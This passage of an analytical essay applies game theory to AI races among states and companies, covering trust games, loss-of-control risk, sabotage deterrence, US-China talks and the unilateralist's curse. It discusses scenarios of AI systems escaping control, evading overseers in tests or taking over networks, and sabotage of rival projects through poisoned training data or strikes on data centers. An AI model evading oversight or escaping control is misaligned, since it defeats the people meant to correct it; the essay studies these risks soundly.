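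In a trust game, each side has a reason to keep an agreement only if it expects the other to keep it. How confident it must be follows from the same table. Compared with holding back, building gains a side (1 − p)W if the rival builds and (1 − p)W − pD if the rival holds back. If the rival holds back with probability h, the expected gain from building is (1 − p)W − h × pD, so a side should hold back when h is above (1 − p)W/(pD).

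| Chance of losing control | Confidence needed if ruin is 9 times as bad as victory is good | Confidence needed if it is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |

A government that considers ruin far worse than victory is good could therefore hold back even if it thinks its rival probably won't. This assumes that the rival's restraint would remove the danger entirely. A government that also feared a company or a third country would need more confidence that its rival would hold back.

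Researchers at RAND found much the same split between two games. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose ordinary or accelerated development, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The first gets A and the second gets B. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, where x is the chance that the other country still gets there first. If either accelerates, both lose c.

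Accelerating against a careful rival gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) but brings a shared loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of the trust game. For example, if the first country gets A = 100, the second gets B = 20, and the careful one has an x = 25 percent chance of winning, acceleration gains 20, so mutual restraint is stable if c is above 20. If the rival accelerates, however, a country loses c whatever it does, so it should accelerate even if c is a million, as in Tan's model.

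Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns on their AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to come soon, those returns matter more than the distant prize. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates, which can keep both careful as long as both do better under mutual care than under mutual acceleration. The threat becomes less effective as AGI gets closer, because the prize matters more. It also works only if each country can detect when the other accelerates.

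*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts from a bleaker prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

### When one side's caution helps even if the other races

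In the games above, one careless side creates the whole danger, so the other side's caution does nothing to reduce it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, only the winner's safety standards determine whether superintelligence gets out of control, so a careful state that wins the race prevents the catastrophe that a careless winner might have caused.

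Each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing has no such risk. The payoff for a safe win is 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, C, is a multiple of that. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The capability gap measures how far one state is ahead. The last variable, σ, is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or speeding up improves the odds of winning.

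Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). At σ = 0.1 this factor is about 4.5, so a state that starts level with its rival wins 82 percent of the time. If the winner takes all, the four outcomes are as follows.

| This state | Rival | Chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
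| Races | Pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% | 0.695 − 0.1226C |
| Pauses | Races | 18.2% | 12.3% | 0.182 − 0.1226C |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 15% | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing too cuts the risk of catastrophe from 12.3 percent to zero, and it is the better choice once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as the prize is good. If the rival races, pausing cuts the risk only from 15 to 12.3 percent and gives up more than half of the state's chance of a safe win, so it is worthwhile only if catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as the prize is good.

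Both states race when the loss from catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of the prize. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust game. When the loss is four times the prize, for instance, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31 percent likely to pause. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. Tan's model has no such range, because in that model a state's caution never reduces the risk from its rival.

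The thresholds change a good deal with the other variables.

| Conditions, with the two states level | Pausing pays if the rival pauses and C is above | Pausing pays even if the rival races and C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but it works more like luck because one state always wins in their formulas. Doubling σ makes pausing attractive because racing no longer improves a state's odds of winning much. A state that thinks speed decides the race should use a low value.

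Suppose instead that one state has a clear lead and would win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike, with σ again at 0.1. The leader should pause once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Above that both pause, and neither has to trust the other, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did.

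"Pause" is a misleading word here, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, at full safety, and collects the prize. Each expects 0.5 from this, which makes restraint attractive. A moratorium in which nobody built anything would be worth as much as the two governments value the present balance of power. If they valued it at less than half the prize, the thresholds would be higher than 1.6 and 8.9.

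The assumption that careful development is fully safe is also generous. If it still carried a 10 percent risk of losing control, pausing would remove only a third of the danger. Two of the seven coauthors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a public call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. The calculations still hold, but they support proceeding carefully more directly than they support a ban. *The Selfish Moratorium*, on the blog of KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, also makes clear that identifying the conditions under which a moratorium would serve a state's interest does not establish that they hold today.

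### Rivals that can watch and respond

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses once, without seeing what the other does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, instead models two firms that can adjust how fast they develop AI at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits for good. If both firms keep exactly level with safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they run no risk.

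A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. The outcome changes at two cutoffs in the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race ahead of safety.

If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even counting the danger, so they race. Above that level, both would prefer to pace together. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up profit growth worth (1 − g)α, and as long as the hazard is below that, the best reply to a racing rival is to race. So between the two cutoffs, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing. Above the higher cutoff, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, since this lowers the danger until the rival catches up.

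In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until a racing rival draws level, and then races too, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. A slightly greater hazard would make restraint worthwhile even against a racing rival. The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the range of hazards in which the firms need to trust each other grows with the harm that each one's progress does to the other.

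Even when pacing is stable, the firms may race on if their technology is already far ahead of safety, although they would have paced had they started earlier. Waiting for safety to catch up would leave them exposed to disaster for a long time while they lost growth. Tan describes a similar effect at the end of a race, but this one comes from the size of the accumulated danger.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal models become visible to its rival only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay, so the firm can race in secret and build a lead before the rival responds. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay, and above the higher one it survives any delay. In between, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the values above and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable delay is about seven times longer at a hazard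 of 0.9 than at 0.6, so firms that fear disaster less need closer inspection. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track internal research, which would in effect shorten the delay.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, covers firms that cannot restart once they stop. In this setting, the danger comes only from advancing the technology and ends when both firms have stopped. Past a certain level of risk, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. If each firm can see what the other does, either can stop first and count on the other to follow, so neither goes past that level. The rival's reason for racing disappears when the other side stops, so it does not go ahead regardless.

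Competition still takes both firms further than they would otherwise go. In one example, firms with fixed market shares stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, but firms whose shares depend on who is ahead may continue until it reaches 0.8.

If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, both may keep racing, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can do harm, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that still faster detection removes this problem.

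### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement is about whether one side's restraint reduces the danger while the other side races, and whether that restraint can change what the other side does.

| Model | Danger if only one side holds back | The rival's behavior | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Unchanged | Deploys regardless | None on when deployment starts |
| Abraham and colleagues | Unchanged | Chooses at the same time | Can make mutual restraint stable, but never restraint by one side alone |
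| Roussel and colleagues | Lower, because the careful side may win | Chooses at the same time | Makes mutual restraint stable, and eventually restraint by one side alone |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Lower while a leader slows down | Watches and responds | The same, but secrecy weakens restraint |

Tan also assumes that the developers' systems are equally risky. If one developer believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, D affects its decision again, as a reason to hurry. Tan calls this effect the "saviour premium". A developer that believed its rival's system was safer would have an equally strong reason to hold back.

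None of these assumptions is specific to AI, and nuclear winter doesn't exactly match any one row. A side that fired nothing might halve the soot from a large war but would prevent less than half of the cooling, because cooling does not rise in proportion to soot. Its restraint would still help, as it does in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

Fear of nuclear winter could give a leader a reason to strike first if he were sure that the enemy was about to fire. Striking enemy missiles in farmland would make less smoke than letting them hit the cities they were aimed at. If he believed that a first strike would destroy most of them, he might expect it to put less soot in the air than waiting would. The fear would restrain him again only if he came to think that the enemy might not fire.

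## States seeking decisive advantage through superintelligence

A bid for decisive advantage through superintelligence resembles a disarming first strike, but the ruin would come from the builder's own AI system instead of from the smoke of nuclear fires. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to superintelligence should also accept that the race is too dangerous. They reasoned from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and did not try to show that superintelligence is near or even possible.

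### From the case for racing to the case against it

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think such an advantage would require a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise. The new system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a rival could otherwise still destroy American cities.

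Advocates of racing also assume that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. Defensive realism, the view in political science that states mainly seek security, fits the usual argument that the United States must win the race to keep China from dominating it.

If both assumptions hold, a race could lead to war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected an American project to disarm it would have a strong reason to attack the project first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and they find a problem with each. If China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. If Washington tried to keep the project secret, construction,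 power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing also makes loss of control more harmful and more likely. A system that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces would threaten its makers' survival if it escaped their control. A sudden advantage would require AI to improve very fast, perhaps by doing AI research itself, and methods that controlled one version might fail on a much stronger one soon afterward. Competition would also draw people and money away from safety.

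Even a system that obeyed orders could harm the country that built it. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy, for example, could end liberal democracy in the United States. A company, a project leader or a few security officials would control the system, and they would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A government in a race would also build it quickly and in secret, without public input.

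| Danger in a race | Whose decision does the harm | Does it remain if no rival can respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack or sabotage | A rival government's | No |
| Loss of control | No government's | Yes |
| Concentrated power at home | That of whoever controls the system | Yes |

Of Katzke and Futerman's reasons for a government to give up the race to superintelligence, only loss of control and concentrated power are blowback. Fear of a preventive attack is ordinary deterrence, so a government that gave up the race for that reason would not be deterring itself.

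The prospect of concentrated power also restrains people unevenly, because only people who expect to lose by it will fear it. A president who expected to command the system might count its power over his own country as a gain. Legislators, judges and voters have more to fear, but they may not hear of a secret project in time. A one-party state has no liberal democracy to lose, though its leaders might worry that a rival faction would seize the system.

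Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those values, a state should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same, so even inspections that are far from perfect could sustain an agreement. But the threshold is this low because racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, the threshold would be 50 percent, and if it were worth more than 10, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. A value as low as 2 makes sense only if the dangers are as great as Katzke and Futerman say.

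A government can also accept both assumptions and race without contradicting itself. It may understand the military value of superintelligence and be confident, rightly or wrongly, that it can control the system. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt that it can, but those reasons will restrain a government only if it finds them convincing.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AI made the United States many times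 richer, North Korea could still threaten American cities.

To escape that threat, the owner of superintelligence would need a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable system could not reliably estimate its chances of success. The enemy could make the task harder by using decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Fearon points out that smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and could smuggle a small nuclear device the same way.

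He concedes that none of this would help against an AI system that could brainwash the enemy's leaders. But he argues that if we may assume any power that physics allows, racing makes no sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. This is close to Katzke and Futerman's worry about concentrated power.

Leaders may not share Fearon's doubts. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A mistaken fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could still provoke an attack.

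*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises a different doubt, about how large a lead a state would need. If AI advances through many levels of capability, a one-level lead may not be decisive. A state might need to reach level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. Such a lead is hard to build because catching up is usually cheaper than advancing the frontier, and because rivals can steal the finished system. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies generally rank at two or three, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

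AI that rapidly improved itself might still give one state a large lead. But very fast progress also makes loss of control more likely, and if the system escaped, no government would hold the advantage.

Doubts about decisive advantage strengthen self-deterrence if they reduce the value of victory more than the harm from losing control. Katzke and Futerman assume that an escaped system could defeat great powers, and infer that it would be devastating. Fearon's argument casts doubt on that assumption, but it probably reduces the danger less than it reduces the value of victory. Nuclear weapons protect a state from a hostile government because that government has cities to lose. An escaped AI system would have no cities, and although it would need data centers and power, a government that bombed those would destroy its own infrastructure. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems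 that threaten security by their own actions.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if a state can gain a decisive advantage with little risk of losing control. Suppose a specialized system could locate every enemy submarine and mobile launcher but could not pursue goals of its own. Its owner would get most of the military benefit and would still risk a preventive attack, but would have much less to fear from the system itself. The argument applies best to a general system that acts independently, and Katzke and Futerman expect a decisive advantage to require one.

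A government unsure whether the advantage would be decisive could also prepare to survive a rival's success. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

### Losing control or losing to a rival

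Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which 40 percent of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. In a 2023 review, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be very confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

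The survey is a weak guide for a government deciding today. The experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and more recent estimates put that date much sooner. The survey question was also about whether power-seeking systems would appear, but a government needs to know how likely it is to lose control of its own system if it races. If that risk is 15 percent, as Roussel and colleagues assumed, a state that would be safe if it held back should race only if ruin is less than about six times as bad as victory is good.

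In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are much more pessimistic about one route to superintelligence, in which AI systems do all the AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" in that case, partly because nobody could test the later stages repeatedly without risking disaster.

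Optimists answer that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them as assistants, so faster AI progress also speeds up safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. They add that safety work also requires restraint, because a test that shows a system to be unsafe does little good if the developer cannot risk stopping.

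Other people accept the danger and race anyway because they fear defeat more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treats loss of control as a reason to get ahead. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," because the leader can use part of it to work on safety.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the case for this view with an example. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. If they consider domination as bad as losing control, they should build it.

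The conclusion depends on that last judgment. Suppose China's system would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping. If the United States holds back, there is then a 2 percent chance that China loses control and an 18 percent chance that it dominates the United States. Building is better only if domination is at least 44 percent as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks that losing control would probably kill everyone might consider domination far less bad than that, while someone who thinks "better dead than Red" would not.

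If building also brought a 12 percent chance of an equally ruinous war that holding back would avoid, the total risk would pass 20 percent and building would be the worse choice. It would also be the worse choice if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent. In both cases the risk of blowback would still be 10 percent, so a government that held back for either reason would not be deterring itself any more than before.

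Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety work. They argue that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then persuade China to accept American terms or overthrow its government with bearable losses. The American government would also have to want to use the lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Katzke and Futerman argue that a larger lead gives China more reason to attack, while a narrow lead leaves little time for safety work.

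### Restraint through sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials in a race to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind, so they do not count on governments to hold back out of fear of their own AI. They want officials' limit to be closer to the three in a million that Arthur Compton supposedly set for the atomic bomb.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that restraint comes from rivals. Under what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training data or damage its chips, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling or power supply of the data centers or, in the extreme,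 fire missiles at the data centers themselves.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the leading AI powers. Nobody can reliably protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still reach it. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments agree on which acts count as escalation, put large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a center that only runs consumer services.

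This scheme is not self-deterrence, because the harm comes from a rival's decision. It would not restrain the builder if rivals lost their hackers and missiles. While rivals had them, it would restrain a government certain it could control its AI as much as one that feared losing control.

Fear of losing control of the AI still plays a part, but mainly among rivals of the state building it. A rival has a reason to sabotage the project because an escaped AI system could harm every country. The rival would fear another state's mistake, much as a neutral country might fear smoke from a nuclear war it had tried to prevent.

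It is doubtful that sabotage would deter anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers make dangerous systems without huge data centers, so sabotage can at best delay such systems. If AI made projects hard to hack, missiles would be the only remaining means of sabotage, and a government that wrongly suspected a secret training run might fire them at a nuclear power.

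Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war over a rival's data centers while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would rise if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two nuclear precedents, neither of which led to an attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

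### What Washington and Beijing have done

American officials have talked about a race for years. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that China could easily see such a facility by satellite and would not sit idle during construction. The title of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan included "Winning the Race". Rendall and colleagues quote a September 2026 slogan from the president, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

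The government has been less single-minded in practice. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, and it allows Nvidia to ship H200 chips there under certain conditions. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle who rules the world would have little reason to equip its rival. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download.

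None of this suggests that Washington was afraid of losing control. Officials have resisted regulation, arguing that it would help competitors, and have mostly left the race to companies. Commercial interest and doubt about superintelligence explain the chip sales better than fear does.

Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors," many of them in the technology industry, which benefits from the story. They also cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Public evidence cannot rule out a secret project. Rendall and colleagues also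 warn that American talk of a race could push China into racing.

If China is not racing to build superintelligence, its leaders may have reasons other than fear of their own AI. They might doubt that superintelligence is possible, prefer to spread ordinary AI through the economy, or lack the chips to compete.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. At their September summit in Washington, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs.

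In Shenzhen in November, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He presented this as separate from the competition for AI supremacy (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how human involvement would work, and Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

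Xi's appeals may reflect real fear, but they are weak evidence of it because China would gain if the United States slowed down, much as the Soviet Union stood to gain from Western fear of nuclear winter. The incident channel would help each government respond to the other's accidents, but it would not slow either country's AI development.

The promise to keep humans in charge comes closer to self-deterrence, because a government that kept it would give up some speed in battle to avoid being drawn into war by its own machines. But the promise limits only how armed forces use AI, and they could still build more powerful systems. Governments may also make it because they fear retaliation after a mistaken attack. A government afraid only of its own AI would keep humans in charge whether or not its rival promised the same.

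### How to recognize fear of losing control

If a government stopped short of building superintelligence, its reason would be hard to identify. It might have feared sabotage, run out of money or chips, doubted that the technology would work, or wanted to please voters. Showing that fear of losing control had restrained it would require evidence that these other reasons could not explain.

The timing of restraint would help show its cause. Suppose a government paused a project when tests showed the system evading its overseers, and resumed when researchers fixed the problem. If neither the threat of sabotage nor the supply of chips had changed in the meantime, fear of losing control would be the best explanation. A government afraid of sabotage would instead speed up once it had secured its data centers.

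A government's spending would also help show whether it fears its rivals or the AI system. Burying data centers and hunting for spies protects a project from rivals but does little to stop the system from escaping. Heavy spending on control research, with the authority to halt work when that research fails, would suggest fear of the system. So would a damaging delay that the government kept secret, since a secret delay could not win over voters or slow a rival. CIA analysts similarly proposed watching Soviet food stockpiles for signs that Moscow believed in nuclear winter.

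Sharing safety methods would be more ambiguous. Rendall and colleagues recommend it, noting that the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A state that did the same with AI would show that it feared a rival losing control of its AI, but it could still keep racing.

The best evidence of self-deterrence would be records, written before a decision, showing that officials estimated the chance of losing control, compared it with the danger of falling behind, and changed their plans as a result. Historians have notes of this kind from the Cuban missile crisis, but similar records about AI may stay secret for decades, and in the United States companies make many of the relevant decisions.

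## AI companies that think their own work could be catastrophic

Governments rarely say how likely they think they are to lose control of AI, but the heads of several AI companies have openly discussed the danger. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which Tan reproduces. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built far more capable systems.

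In March 2024 Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI the year before, put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 percent. In September 2025 Amodei said in Washington that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He also worries about terrorism and economic disruption, so his figure for loss of control alone is presumably lower.

Amodei's warnings became more urgent in 2026. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023." In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet".

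In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, added a comment predicting "unprecedented social and safety risks".

### Reasons for going ahead

If holding back were safe, accepting a 25 percent chance of ruin would make sense only to someone who thought ruin was less than three times as bad as success was good. Someone who compares AI with nuclear war is unlikely to think that.

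But a leader's estimate of the danger from AI in general differs from p, the chance that his own company's decision causes the ruin. He may think AI has a 25 percent chance of ending badly if his company builds it and a 27 percent chance if his company stays out. When ruin is far worse than success is good, the formula for a dangerous status quo reduces to comparing those two numbers, so he goes ahead. His case for building then depends on whether his company really lowers the risk.

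Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small."

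He also thinks a careful company can make its competitors more responsible, a strategy he calls the Race to the Top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

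The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this justification in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also points out that, as Amodei admits, the Race to the Top still works from second place. So the strategy may justify staying close to the leading companies, but it is a weaker reason to push the technology forward.

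Money is a simpler explanation. According to Quartz, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record. In the formula, the founders and investors of an AI company have an unusually large W, while everyone on Earth would bear the loss if the system escaped. A leader may sincerely believe his company makes the world safer and still find that easier to believe because it is profitable.

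### The saviour premium

The saviour premium arises in Tan's model when a company thinks itself safer than its rival, so that the cost of a shared catastrophe, D, no longer cancels. Let π_self be the chance that this company would keep its system under control, and π_rival the chance that its rival would. As before, V is the prize and I the investment, and the loser of the race gets none of the prize. The payoffs are:

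Going first: π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I

Letting the rival go first: −(1 − π_rival)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of going first:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the saviour premium. It grows with D, so if the company thinks itself safer, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to hurry. Deployment starts when the prize reaches

V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

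Suppose the investment is 10 and the company thinks it would keep control 80 percent of the time and its rival 75 percent.

| Cost of catastrophe to each company | Saviour premium | Prize at which the company deploys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | −50 |

A negative prize means that the company would deploy a system even if it lost money by doing so. If it puts the cost of a catastrophe at 1,000, it would accept a loss of up to 50, because it believes that going first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. By this reasoning, the people who most fear AI should be the most eager to build it first.

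The premium depends on the rival being very likely to deploy. Let k be the chance that the rival deploys if this company waits. Going first lowers the risk of catastrophe only if k is above (1 − π_self)/(1 − π_rival), which is 80 percent in this example. If the company thinks its rival is only 50 percent likely to deploy, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to wait, and the company should do so if the prize is below 106.

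Both companies may also each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong. If they race, both have less time for safety research. On Tan's curve for safety research, a company that halved its research time would reduce its chance of control from 80 to 55 percent, making it much more dangerous than the rival it had feared.

Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Musk. Musk, for example, presented xAI as a corrective to companies he thought were building untrustworthy AI. Amodei rejected the description in his November essay. He described the Race to the Top as setting an example that other companies feel pressed to follow, and denied that it is an attempt to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. But in the same essay he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," which applies the saviour's argument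 to governments.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Even companies that wanted only what was best for the world could release a dangerous system too readily, because only one of them has to decide to do it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several actors can go ahead, the one with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to do so, and its estimate is probably the most mistaken.

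Suppose five companies could each release a powerful system, and any release would make the world worse off by 1 on some scale. Each company has to estimate this effect, and its estimate is right on average but typically about 1 too high or too low. The five estimates might be −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. Four companies hold back, but the fifth releases its system and all five suffer the consequences, even though their average estimate, −0.94, is nearly correct.

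If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a harmful release rises quickly with the number of companies.

| Companies able to release the system | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The five companies could avoid most of these mistakes by combining what they know. If they released the system only when their average estimate was positive, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. A majority vote would cut it to 3 percent. A company that could not consult the others could still allow for the curse by releasing only when its own estimate was above about 0.8. If all five did this, together they would be no more dangerous than a single company that released on any positive estimate.

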